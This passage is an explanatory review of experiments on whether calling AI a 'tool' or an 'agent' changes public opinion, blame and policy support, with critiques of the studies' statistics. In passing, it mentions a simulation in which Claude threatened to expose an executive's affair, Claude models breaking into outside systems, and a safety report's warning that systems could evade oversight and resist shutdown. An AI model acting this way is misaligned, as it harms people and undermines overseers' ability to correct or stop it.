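Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave a speech on 30 November 2026 that the government published under a title including the words "humans must remain in control of AI". He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, which would be hard to reconcile with its being merely a tool. He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these would in itself forbid a company to build an autonomous agent. Burnham also indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a law on AI, Business Quarter reported, although a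 parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

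## Experiments that change only the wording

Politicians, executives and campaigners choose between "tool" and "agent" as though the choice will affect their audience. Several teams have tested this by presenting AI as an instrument in one version of a text and as an actor in the other. Their results suggest that reading such a text once does little to change what people think of AI in general, though the wording may affect whom they hold responsible for a particular event.

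### Editing the same articles two ways

*How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. The researchers took published articles about AI and made two versions of each, one with as much anthropomorphic language as possible and one with as little as possible. Some articles were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the others were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each reader received three articles, seven or eight pages in all, about one of the two technologies.

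The team swapped verbs, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and changed the AI's role in the sentence from the one acting to "an instrument or tool used by people". For example, recommender systems are "smart engines which make predictions" about what you might want to buy in the human-like version, and "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" in the plain one. One headline went from "Large language models can do jaw-dropping things" to "We can use large language models to produce impressive outputs".

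Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading their articles. After the team removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained, 718 of whom had read one of the four edited packets.

On 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured no effect of wording, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2 (moderate evidence). The result was unclear for the question of whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

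### The packet on AI's dangers

A null result would mean little if nobody changes their mind about AI during a short survey, so Hou and colleagues gave the other 97 people a packet of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks. One came from a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google to warn about the technology. Another described a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

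The table shows the Bayes factors for the two results. The middle column compares human-like with plain wording across both technologies, and the last column compares answers before and after the danger packet.

| Outcome | Human-like or plain wording | Danger packet |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
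| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | Unclear (2.2 for no change) |
| People losing control of AI | 7.1 for no effect | Unclear (1.5 for no change) |
| AI replacing people at work (six questions combined) | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 for no effect | About 147,000 for a change |

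People who read a packet of articles about the dangers of AI came to see it as worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The packet had no clear effect on answers to any of the six separate questions about work. The articles kept their original wording, which often describes AI systems as acting and scheming, so the packet combined alarming facts with agent framing. The result shows that reading can change opinions within a session, but not that the facts alone caused the change.

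Surprisingly, the danger packet had no clear effect on fear of losing control, one of its main subjects. The survey's design may explain this. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The first set was mild, with statements such as that people may rely on AI too much for important decisions. The second was stronger, with statements such as that people may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, presumably because the later statements are harder to accept. But it fell by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale after the danger packet, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The danger packet may well have increased the fear, but the stronger statements hid the increase.

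The same averages suggest that the technology people read about mattered more than the wording. Agreement fell by about 0.36 points among people who had read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. For each technology, the human-like and plain versions differed by no more than 0.13 points. Using film recommendations as the example may therefore do more to make AI sound manageable than calling it a tool.

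Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before reading, and a different one afterwards. People who had read the danger packet used more human-like language the second time (Bayes factor 2,671), though the change of picture could account for some of the increase. The evidence weakly favoured no difference between readers of the human-like and plain packets. If the danger packet caused the increase, frightening information can lead people to talk about AI as an actor. In public debate, fear and agent framing might then occur together even if the framing caused none of the fear.

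### How small an effect the experiment could miss

These Bayes factors depend on the assumption that any effect would be fairly large. For five-point questions, Hou and colleagues compared "no effect" with effects of typically about half a point. The published averages and p-values imply that individual changes on the loss-of-control questions had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so half a point is an effect size (d) of about 0.6. That is a lot to expect from changing verbs in three articles.

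The team also repeated the analysis for each technology with the expected effect halved. In the original analysis, 17 of the 26 comparisons (13 outcomes for each technology) favoured no effect by a factor of at least 3. With the smaller expected effect, only five did. The others became unclear, and none favoured an effect.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, readers were about 0.04 points more worried about losing control after the human-like packets than after the plain ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 points less worried to 0.15 points more. The top of that range is close to d = 0.2, so a medium-sized effect is very unlikely. But the experiment can't exclude an effect of 0.04, the average in the metaphor meta-analysis for experiments that changed only a few words.

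Hou and colleagues accept that small effects may exist and may build up as people encounter the same language repeatedly. Also, 89% of their participants had used a chatbot, and wording may have more influence on people who have not.

### Trust in a product

Many critics of anthropomorphic language worry that it makes people trust AI too much. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two studies with 954 participants in total. The team included the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the term "AI".

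The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two military drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. For each pair, participants saw the human-like description of one product, chosen at random, and the plain description of the other. They then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both in turn.

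Across both studies, people chose the human-like description 51.0% of the time for their own use (2,544 of 4,985 choices) and 50.9% of the time for users in general. Chance could explain both differences from an even split. With so many choices, even a 55% preference in either direction would have been clearly distinguishable from chance.

Some of the plain descriptions came close to tool framing. In the second study, an app called Cameron either "helps you organize and answer your emails" or is "a system you can use" to do so. Across the four products described this way, including a financial planner, participants choosing for personal use picked the version in which the product acts 55% of the time. Their choices for users in general split evenly. In the first study, which made the same kind of edit to descriptions of self-driving vehicles and drones, the version that acts received only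 47% of choices for personal use. The combined figure for the two studies is 51%. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether people welcome initiative in an email app but dislike it in a drone. Inie and colleagues concluded that the type of product, in combination with the wording, mattered more than human-like wording alone.

Participants' comments showed that some did not realise the plainly described products were AI. The plain description of Cameron replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one person wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", when the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". An experiment that removes the name along with the human-like verbs may therefore measure dislike of the label "AI" rather than the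 effect of picturing AI as a tool.

Other people said they had picked the lesser of two evils. A forced choice shows which product someone prefers, but not whether they trust either. It would also fail to detect wording that changed trust in both products equally, for example if one human-like description made a reader warier of AI in general.

### Blame for bad medical advice

Grammar can affect blame when no machine is involved. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) starts from an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a restaurant fire. Readers blamed a Mrs Smith more, and held her liable for more money, when she "toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Another team has since replicated the result.

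Petersen and Almor applied the idea to AI. They asked 122 students in South Carolina to read a story about Dr. A.I., a language model from a company called Health A.I. The model recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital, and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the story mentions the company first, as the program's creator. The students then rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100. The table gives the averages.

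| Who is responsible? | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages show almost no effect. But many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and an average describes such clustered answers poorly, so the researchers relied instead on a statistical model for ordered ratings that also accounted for how much experience students had with AI.

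The effect of wording on how responsible students held the AI depended on their experience (interaction p = 0.032). Students with little experience blamed the AI more in the agent version, but those with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that people without their own picture of how AI works adopt whichever one the text offers.

The paper reports that the agent version reduced blame for the company among all students, especially those with more experience. This is the most important finding for regulation, because it would mean that companies can escape some blame by describing their products as agents. Yet the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version, as was the median (72 against 71).

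A model with an interaction can disagree with the averages in this way because it allows the effect of wording to vary:

effect of agent wording = a + b × experience

The number *a* is the effect for a student whose experience is coded as zero in the model, not the average effect across all the students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent wording raised the company's blame by 10 points among the 80 students with below-average experience and lowered it by 11 points among the other 42. The overall average would rise by nearly 3 points, even though blame fell among about a third of the students.

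This explains how the two results could both be correct, but the published model doesn't match its description. In the model for company blame, *a* is negative and *b* is positive, so the effect must shrink as experience increases, and may eventually reverse, whichever version of the story the researchers coded as the baseline. The signs therefore can't support both the claim that agent wording reduced blame and the claim that it did so more strongly among experienced students.

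The coefficients in the model for the AI's responsibility have the same signs. If the researchers coded both models the same way, inexperienced students blamed the company more in the agent version, and experienced students blamed it less. That would fit the averages, since most students had little experience, but it would differ from the finding the researchers report.

The result for the company therefore deserves very little weight. The result for the AI is more coherent but still tentative, because it comes from a small group of students and barely reaches statistical significance. The two stories also differed in more than grammar, since only the agent version called the recommendation an error. Both versions gave the program the human title "Dr." and ended with families preparing to sue the company. That ending may have led participants to blame the company whatever the wording.

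Other evidence on experience is mixed. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that it was named Paul and waited "patiently" through the lunch break. The same team found no effect among technology students, although it had also changed its methods. Inie and colleagues found no link between people's knowledge of computers and their preference for human-like descriptions.

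### Who gains when AI is the artist

An older experiment contrasts tool and agent framing more directly. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 and announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". A French art collective had selected and printed the image, using a method others had developed. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case to study how language affects credit and blame. About 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. One version presented the AI as a human artist's tool, and the other as an artist itself.

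The agent version made the AI seem more human-like, with an effect size (d) of about 0.3 by a standard conversion. It also led people to hold the AI more responsible (about 0.3), the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible (about 0.35), and the human artist less responsible (about 0.4). When participants divided a sum of money as a reward or a fine, the agent version reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's. The pattern was similar whether the story ended with a prestigious sale or a copyright violation.

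These results complicate the argument, common in legal discussions, that human-like verbs shift blame away from companies. In the art experiment, participants who read about the AI as an agent assigned less responsibility to the person using it and more to the person who had built its algorithm. Tool framing had the opposite effect, which could suit a company that sells AI to others. In the Dr. A.I. story, by contrast, one company both built the system and offered it to the public, so there was no separate professional user to share the blame. People may think about authorship differently from injury, so the art experiment is only indirect evidence about medical or financial harm.

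Hou and colleagues found neither pattern. Their participants first read a packet of articles, worded in either human-like or plain terms. They then ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility in short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies. The rankings were much the same in both groups. But only the articles differed between the groups, and the scenarios were identical. In the other two experiments, the wording described the event that people were judging. A headline about an AI that "made an error" could plausibly affect who gets the blame for that error without changing how readers judge later errors.

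### From plain language to "AI is a tool"

Hou and colleagues counted a sentence as plain only if they had changed both the verb and the AI's role, so that "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". The change of role corresponds to tool framing, which involves more than removing human-like words from a text.

Their experiment can't separate the effect of making people the subject of the sentence from the effect of changing the verbs, but its result is still relevant to tool framing. If making people the subject had a large effect on opinion, the combined edits should have shown it, unless the new verbs happened to push opinion the other way.

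The plain packets were also a weak form of tool framing. The researchers wanted to preserve each article's meaning, so they did not add reassurances such as Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. The plain packet on language models even kept the statement that nobody fully understands how the models work, which undermines the idea of a tool under its user's control. A politician's assurance that AI is only a tool might therefore have more effect than the edits did, but partly because it makes a factual claim. None of these experiments tested the demand that AI must remain a tool.

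It is also unclear why the change in wording did not change opinions. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers how human-like or autonomous the AI in the articles seemed. Readers may not have noticed the edits, or they may have seen the AI as more of an actor without finding it more threatening. Epstein and colleagues found that their stories did change how human-like the AI seemed, but they asked about credit and blame, not danger.

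None of the teams asked whether governments should regulate AI. Hou and colleagues came closest by asking how much safety testing can achieve, but the answers don't show which policies people would support. Someone who doubts that testing works may want a ban on the riskiest systems, or may think a testing law would be pointless.

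## The FrameWorks Institute's tests of defining AI as a computer process

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit research group in Washington that advises campaigners on wording, surveyed 7,867 American adults about how strongly they supported policies such as a new federal department for AI. Most of them first read a short message about AI. The institute published the research in May 2026 in a brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, and a methods supplement with the same title. Neither document reports how any message affected support for those policies.

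The published results cover beliefs about AI, such as whether it is conscious, needs people to work, or can be biased. They are relevant to tool framing because the institute's first recommendation is to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data.

### How the research developed

The institute's chief executive described how the project began in Response-ability.tech's interview *Nat Kendall-Taylor* (2021). The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, was funding groups that worked on algorithmic justice and facial recognition, but they were struggling to get their message across. The foundation commissioned FrameWorks to find out how Americans thought about AI and which wording would help.

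| Stage | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interviews on how people think about AI | October 2020 | 25 |
| Short interviews testing metaphors | December 2022 | 50 |
| Pilot survey of five definitions | Before the experiments | 250 |
| Three survey experiments | July 2022 to March 2023, by the supplement's account | 7,867 |
| Six discussion groups | August 2023 | 36 |
| Short interviews testing longer messages | August 2024 | 50 |

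The dates given for the experiments and the discussion groups can't all be right. The experiments reportedly ended in March 2023, but according to the FrameWorks Institute supplement, the researchers used discussion groups held in August 2023 to prepare messages for them. The rest of the account would fit if the experiments ran exactly a year later, from July 2023 to March 2024.

Either way, most of the research was done before chatbots were widely used, and all of it before AI agents were. The people FrameWorks interviewed in 2020 thought of Alexa and Fitbit watches when asked about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about three in ten Americans thought first of chatbots, and 48% had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The missing year also matters because opinion shifted during it. The share of Americans who were more concerned than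 excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and was also 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### The two definitions

In the pilot, participants first explained AI in their own words. Many described computation or something that people program, but some described a sentient, autonomous being. The participants then rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", read one of the five definitions, and rated the statements again.

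The FrameWorks Institute supplement reports that two definitions worked best. The shorter one describes AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The longer one also describes AI as a way to find patterns, but adds that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Neither definition contains the word "tool", although "is used" implies a user. They also don't address whether AI can pursue a goal or act without supervision, so they convey only part of tool framing.

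Participants' understanding improved on average after they read a definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But every participant read a definition, so the researchers had no comparison group. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think or have guessed what the researchers want. Some of the statements, such as that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", also nearly repeated the definitions participants had just read.

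The supplement gives no scores for the pilot. Its scoring key marks some false beliefs for reverse scoring but not others, so a combined score calculated that way would count agreement that AI can think like a human as better understanding.

### Beliefs about consciousness, autonomy and bias

The clearest change was in beliefs about consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute brief reports that people in the pilot were more inclined to reject the idea that AI is developing a consciousness after reading the shorter definition. The longer definition also led people to focus less on sentient AI, and its readers were the most likely to say their understanding had changed. This is unsurprising, since the longer definition included an explicit statement that AI is not conscious.

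The brief's evidence on autonomy comes mostly from conversations. People in the discussion groups who saw the shorter definition began to talk about AI as a technology that needs human involvement. The longer definition seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over", and they started to describe AI as something people can control.

The brief doesn't say how many people changed their minds in this way. It also credits the longer definition with the same effect in the short interviews, but nobody there read that definition alone. All six messages in the 2024 interviews began with it, then mentioned everyday uses of AI and added a paragraph on a subject such as corporate power or the people who build AI systems. Any of these parts could have made AI seem more controllable. The surveys included no question about AI taking over, so they can't show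 whether the definition had this effect.

The researchers also asked participants whether AI needs people. In the third experiment, some participants read the longer definition followed by a description of how people choose the data, design the system, monitor it and interpret the results. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4% lower than in the control group for one version of this message and 6.2% lower for another, but only one of these differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both groups had read that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it", so their answers partly measured whether they remembered the message.

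The findings on bias are less consistent. The brief says that the shorter definition led people in the pilot to doubt that AI is always unbiased and accurate, but later says that a definition alone "doesn't seem to be enough" to make people understand that AI can be biased. The second statement probably reflects the first survey experiment, the only one in which some people read just a definition and others read nothing. If so, the effect seen in the pilot weakened when the researchers added a control group. The supplement gives no figures for either definition alone.

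FrameWorks also warns that the longer definition might make matters worse, because people may conclude that a machine without human awareness is free of human error. Messages that explained bias did more:

- **Flawed data.** Two messages explained that AI is only as good as the data used to train it. They lowered the belief that AI is unbiased by about 3%.
- **Amplifier.** A message that AI amplifies society's biases lowered the same belief by 4%.
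- **Echo.** A message that AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%. A version about society's biases, without the powerful people, raised it by only 1.75%, which was not significant.

Even these results need some caution, because the researchers tested 32 messages in the three experiments, each against several sets of questions, and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. Some differences should therefore reach statistical significance by chance. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 225 people read each message, which gives only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.2.

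### The missing results on policy

All three experiments included questions about policy. In the first, participants rated eight proposals, including federal approval of training data, compulsory audits of data sources and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. They were also asked about halting AI development at existing companies until an independent assessment of its ethical impact was complete. The later experiments had ten proposals, including a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm.

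The FrameWorks Institute supplement lists all these questions but doesn't report the answers. Its four graphs cover beliefs about bias, harm and the need for humans. The institute chose the graphs to support its recommendations, so the missing policy results may have been weak, though they could also have been favourable and left out for another reason. The published figures don't show whether defining AI as a computer process raised support for regulation, lowered it or left it unchanged.

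The FrameWorks Institute states its findings more confidently in its publicity. Its web page for the *Methods Supplement* (2026) says the research proved that the strategies could "build support for a more equitable technological future". *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, its August 2026 guide for campaigners, says that presenting AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight", but gives no figure.

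The short interviews provide the closest published evidence. After reading about the amplifier, people suggested more government regulation, better training for programmers and notices on AI that uses biased information. After reading about corporate power, they suggested open data and stricter rules for the industry. But one of the messages about power included a call to "hold corporations accountable", and none of these interviews had a control group.

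Most of the survey proposals were about data and bias. None would have limited what an AI system may do unsupervised or required tests of whether people can shut it down. The full results would therefore provide little evidence about support for that kind of safety regulation.

### Control by whom?

Two of the institute's findings seem to conflict. People who learned that AI is a computer process began to see it as something humans can control, which FrameWorks considers a step towards supporting regulation. But people who already thought of technology as an objective tool blamed its users when something went wrong, and saw less need to regulate the industry.

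The second finding comes from the 25 long interviews analysed in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021). The participants compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers. They assumed that companies make technology to improve people's lives, so they blamed any harm on the person using it. Their remedies were to train users and to let large technology companies police themselves.

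These participants thought that local, state and federal governments should regulate how AI is used, mainly to stop people with bad intentions. When Conklin and colleagues write that the public underestimates the need for collective action, they are comparing the public's views with those of the researchers and advocates whom FrameWorks had consulted about what the public should understand. The interviews suggest that people who see AI as a tool may favour rules against misuse over rules for the companies that build it.

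The interviews can't show that thinking of AI as a tool causes this preference, because the researchers didn't describe AI as a tool to some participants and differently to others. Trust in technology companies might lead someone both to think of their products as harmless tools and to see little reason to regulate them. The FrameWorks Institute's supplement on the interviews, *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), says that 25 people are too few to be statistically representative, but argues that they were enough to identify common ways of thinking because further interviews had stopped revealing new ones.

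The two findings are consistent if "humans control AI" doesn't specify which humans. Readers who think of users will want them to behave better, while those who think of the company may want rules for it. This may be why FrameWorks advises campaigners to explain who builds AI systems and who profits from them after giving the definition. Conklin and colleagues had recommended presenting AI as "one of many tools" so that people wouldn't see it as a replacement for humans, though the same brief treats the idea of an objective tool as an obstacle.

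FrameWorks also has a different theory of how wording affects policy from the one behind most criticism of tool framing. Critics expect a person who finds AI less autonomous to feel less threatened, and so to want fewer rules. The institute's guide for campaigners argues that people who see AI as an unstoppable force become fatalistic, and that reducing their fear "opens space for accountability and governance". The steps would be:

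wording → perceived human control → belief that rules can work → policy support

Both processes could happen at once, even in the same person. The definition would then make rules seem less necessary but more likely to work, and the effects on policy support could cancel out. FrameWorks' surveys asked whether the government, companies and society as a whole could reduce bias in AI, which could help investigate this, but it has not published those answers either.

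### The case for turning attention to bias

The institute's purpose explains much of this design. The foundation's grantees wanted the public to notice harm from predictive algorithms, which estimate, for example, where crime will happen. FrameWorks and its advisers chose to focus on policing, health care and child welfare.

The institute hoped people would see that AI can cause harm even when no user intends it and the program does exactly what it is told. In one of the institute's examples, a police force uses AI to decide where to send patrols, and the program learns from past arrests. Officers have long policed some Black neighbourhoods more heavily than others, and have therefore made more arrests there. The program predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, so the force sends more patrols to them.

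The 2020 interviews suggested that people were missing such problems. Most participants welcomed surveillance that they thought would catch criminals or child abusers, and one suggested implanting chips in children at risk. They explained away serious errors as glitches. Campaigners with only a few minutes of an audience's attention have good reason to spend it on harm that is already happening. The editors of *Nature* made a similar case in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (discussed in *Big bang, low bar*). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that present harms may also be more persuasive.

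It is less clear that campaigners need to calm fears of a takeover first. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk reduce concern about immediate harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger experiment found no such drop.

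Hoes and Gilardi studied how the public reacts to headlines, so their results don't rule out that legislators and charities with limited time will neglect one problem for the other. But the results suggest that campaigners can explain biased policing software to the public without also claiming that AI will never escape human control.

### Loss of control as a "misconception"

FrameWorks says in its brief that the shorter definition counters the belief that AI has a mind of its own and is an "existential threat" to people. The longer one, it says, separates AI from human intelligence and from "all the existential fears that come with that misconception". The August guide recommends a revised definition, in which AI also uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", and says this version counters "myths about consciousness or autonomy".

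The people in the discussion groups learned that AI has no consciousness and were less afraid that it would take over, but a lack of consciousness does not imply that it won't. A system can act independently without being aware of anything, as the Claude models did when they broke into outside systems in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates autonomy from consciousness with the term "agentic tool", which means a system that can pursue set goals with some autonomy, within objectives and limits that people have given it. The paper uses the term without assuming that such a system has human-like intentions.

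Many experts take loss of control seriously. More than 100 contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), whose advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says people could lose control of systems that learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. None of those abilities requires consciousness. The report also says experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, so a campaigner could fairly call the risk uncertain, but not a misconception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes ways of assessing the risk among its priorities.

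The institute describes the definition in its brief as a starting point for a general audience that leaves out technical detail. The definition suits the scoring programs the project was meant to explain. It is also true of chatbots and agents, which learn from patterns in data, but it omits what agents do with what they have learned, such as writing software and running commands. Even the revised version describes AI as supporting decisions, not carrying them out.

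That omission could affect which rules people support. Someone who accepts the definition has a reason to want audits of training data, since bad data would produce bad patterns. They have no obvious reason to want companies to test whether a model will resist being shut down. FrameWorks asked survey participants about the audits but not about such tests.

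## Experiments that describe an AI as autonomous or not

Testing the whole chain from perceived autonomy to policy support requires asking the same people about autonomy, threat and policy. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read different facts about an invented AI called Corion, then gave their views on AI in general. Those who read that Corion was autonomous thought AI was more harmful, but they were no more inclined to ban advanced AI.

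### Two versions of Corion

Corion is a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and finds and summarises information. In one version it "acts completely independently from others in the world" and can turn itself on at any time. In the other it "does not act independently from others in the world" and can never turn itself on.

Each version consisted of seven such statements and a short story about a cool breeze. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when the room cooled, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on for another calculation. These details fit how 124 Americans explained autonomy in a pilot study, where they described it in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control.

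Everyone then read about Corion's working day, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues could stop. Participants rated Corion's abilities, such as deciding its own goals, from 0 to 100. They also answered two sets of three questions about AI in general, on seven-point scales:

- **Perceived harm** (risk perception), with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".
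- **Support for bans** (policy support), with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans".

Pauketat and colleagues expected autonomy to raise both. They registered their hypotheses and methods before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

### What changed and what didn't

The first experiment varied only whether Corion was described as autonomous. Its 254 participants rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 when it was described as autonomous and 12 when it was not, so the descriptions had the intended effect. Perceived harm was about half a point higher in the autonomous group, an effect size (d) of 0.28. Support for bans was about a quarter of a point higher, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34).

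The effect of autonomy is hard to isolate because people infer feelings from independence. The autonomous Corion also seemed much more able to feel things like pain, although its description hadn't mentioned feelings. The second experiment therefore varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, and the third and fourth varied the two traits independently. For example, a participant might read that Corion was autonomous but felt nothing, or that it had feelings but could not act by itself. Because these participants read about both traits, the last two experiments measure the effect of autonomy more cleanly.

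| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 254 | 741 | 1,451 |
| Effect of autonomy on how autonomous Corion seemed (d) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Effect on perceived harm from AI (d) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Effect on support for bans (d) | 0.12 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 |
| Correlation between perceived harm and support for bans | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The effect sizes for Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published test statistics, which give the size of the differences in support for bans but not their direction. Autonomy may therefore have slightly raised or lowered support. None of the three differences was statistically significant.

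The effect on harm was significant each time, but only barely in Experiment 4 (p = 0.043), where no two descriptions of Corion differed significantly on perceived harm. That includes the pair closest to contrasting an agent with a tool, in which neither Corion had feelings and only one was autonomous.

The harm effect in Experiment 4 was less than half as large as in the earlier two. The drop may be due to chance, or it may have occurred because Experiment 4 left out the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which may have drawn earlier participants' attention to those traits. Public opinion had also changed, since ChatGPT appeared between the second experiment and the third. The average of the three results, with larger samples weighted more heavily, is a d of about 0.16.

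Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm and support for bans in Experiment 2. It had no detectable effect on perceived harm in Experiments 3 and 4, while support for bans fell in Experiment 3 and did not change in Experiment 4.

Pauketat and colleagues also report an average effect of autonomy of d = 0.70. This average combines seven outcomes, so it does not measure the effect on fear specifically, and much of it comes from the very large differences in how autonomous Corion seemed.

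### Why people might feel more threatened without wanting a ban

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what people believe about one AI's abilities may have little effect on the policies they prefer. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about harm were also about robots and AI in general, and readers did generalise from Corion when answering those. Either something else kept their policy answers from changing, or the effect on policy was too small to detect.

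One possible explanation is the choice of policies. The quoted ban is on AI-enhanced humans, and another question asked about a ban on developing sentient AI. Someone alarmed by an assistant that abandons its work to read about the wind may want a rule about such assistants, but the assistant's behavior gives them no obvious reason to oppose enhancing people with AI. Leaving out the question on sentience did not change the first experiment's result.

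A global ban is also drastic, so a reader who goes from slightly to fairly worried may still think it goes too far. A page about Corion does not change that reader's politics or trust in government.

Describing the AI as autonomous may also have given some people a reason to oppose a ban. Participants who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AIs deserve respectful treatment. In Experiment 4 that effect was about d = 0.24, twice the effect on harm. Some people who think an AI deserves respect might hesitate to outlaw its development, which would offset the added fear in others. They could also want a ban so that nobody creates an AI and then mistreats it, and the experiments didn't measure which view people held.

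In the table, people who thought AI more harmful were much more likely to support bans, but these correlations across people don't show what happens when one person's opinion changes. Someone who distrusts new technology in general will probably agree with both sets of statements, and reading about Corion for a few minutes won't make a trusting person distrustful. This explanation fits an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4, which linked the autonomous description, through how autonomous Corion seemed, to perceived harm but not to support for bans.

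### How large a policy effect to expect

Even if fear of AI does cause support for bans, Experiment 4 would probably have missed the effect. Its correlation of 0.58 means that people one standard deviation higher on perceived harm were, on average, 0.58 standard deviations higher on support for bans. Suppose that the whole of this relationship is causal, so that raising perceived harm raises support for bans at the same rate. The autonomous description raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations, so:

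expected effect on support for bans = 0.11 × 0.58 = 0.0638, or about 0.06

The number of people needed to detect an effect of size d follows from a standard formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. For the expected effect:

people per group = 15.68 ÷ 0.0638² ≈ 3,900

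Experiment 4 had about 725 people in each group, which gave it a little under a one-in-four chance of detecting the predicted policy effect. The same calculation predicts policy effects of 0.14 and 0.11 for the earlier experiments. Detecting those would have taken about 770 and 1,350 people per group, but the groups had only about 127 and 370. Pauketat and colleagues tested far more people than most framing experiments do, but none of their experiments was large enough to detect the predicted policy effects reliably.

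An effect of 0.06 is small but could matter in a close vote. If the public were evenly divided on a ban, this effect would raise support to between 52% and 53%.

The calculation's most generous assumption is that the correlation arises entirely because fear changes policy views. If general distrust of technology produces half of the correlation, the expected effect falls to about 0.03, and an experiment would need four times as many people to detect it. The calculation also assumes that autonomy affects policy views only through perceived harm, which would be wrong if respect for AI moves some people's views in the other direction. It also treats 0.11 as exact, although the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.21.

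Together, the three experiments make it unlikely that autonomy has an effect much above d = 0.1 on support for these bans, regardless of the direction of the small differences in Experiments 3 and 4. They can't distinguish an effect of d = 0.06 from none, so the data support a weaker conclusion than the paper's summary of the results, which lists "no effect" of autonomy on policy preferences.

### Robots that can disregard commands

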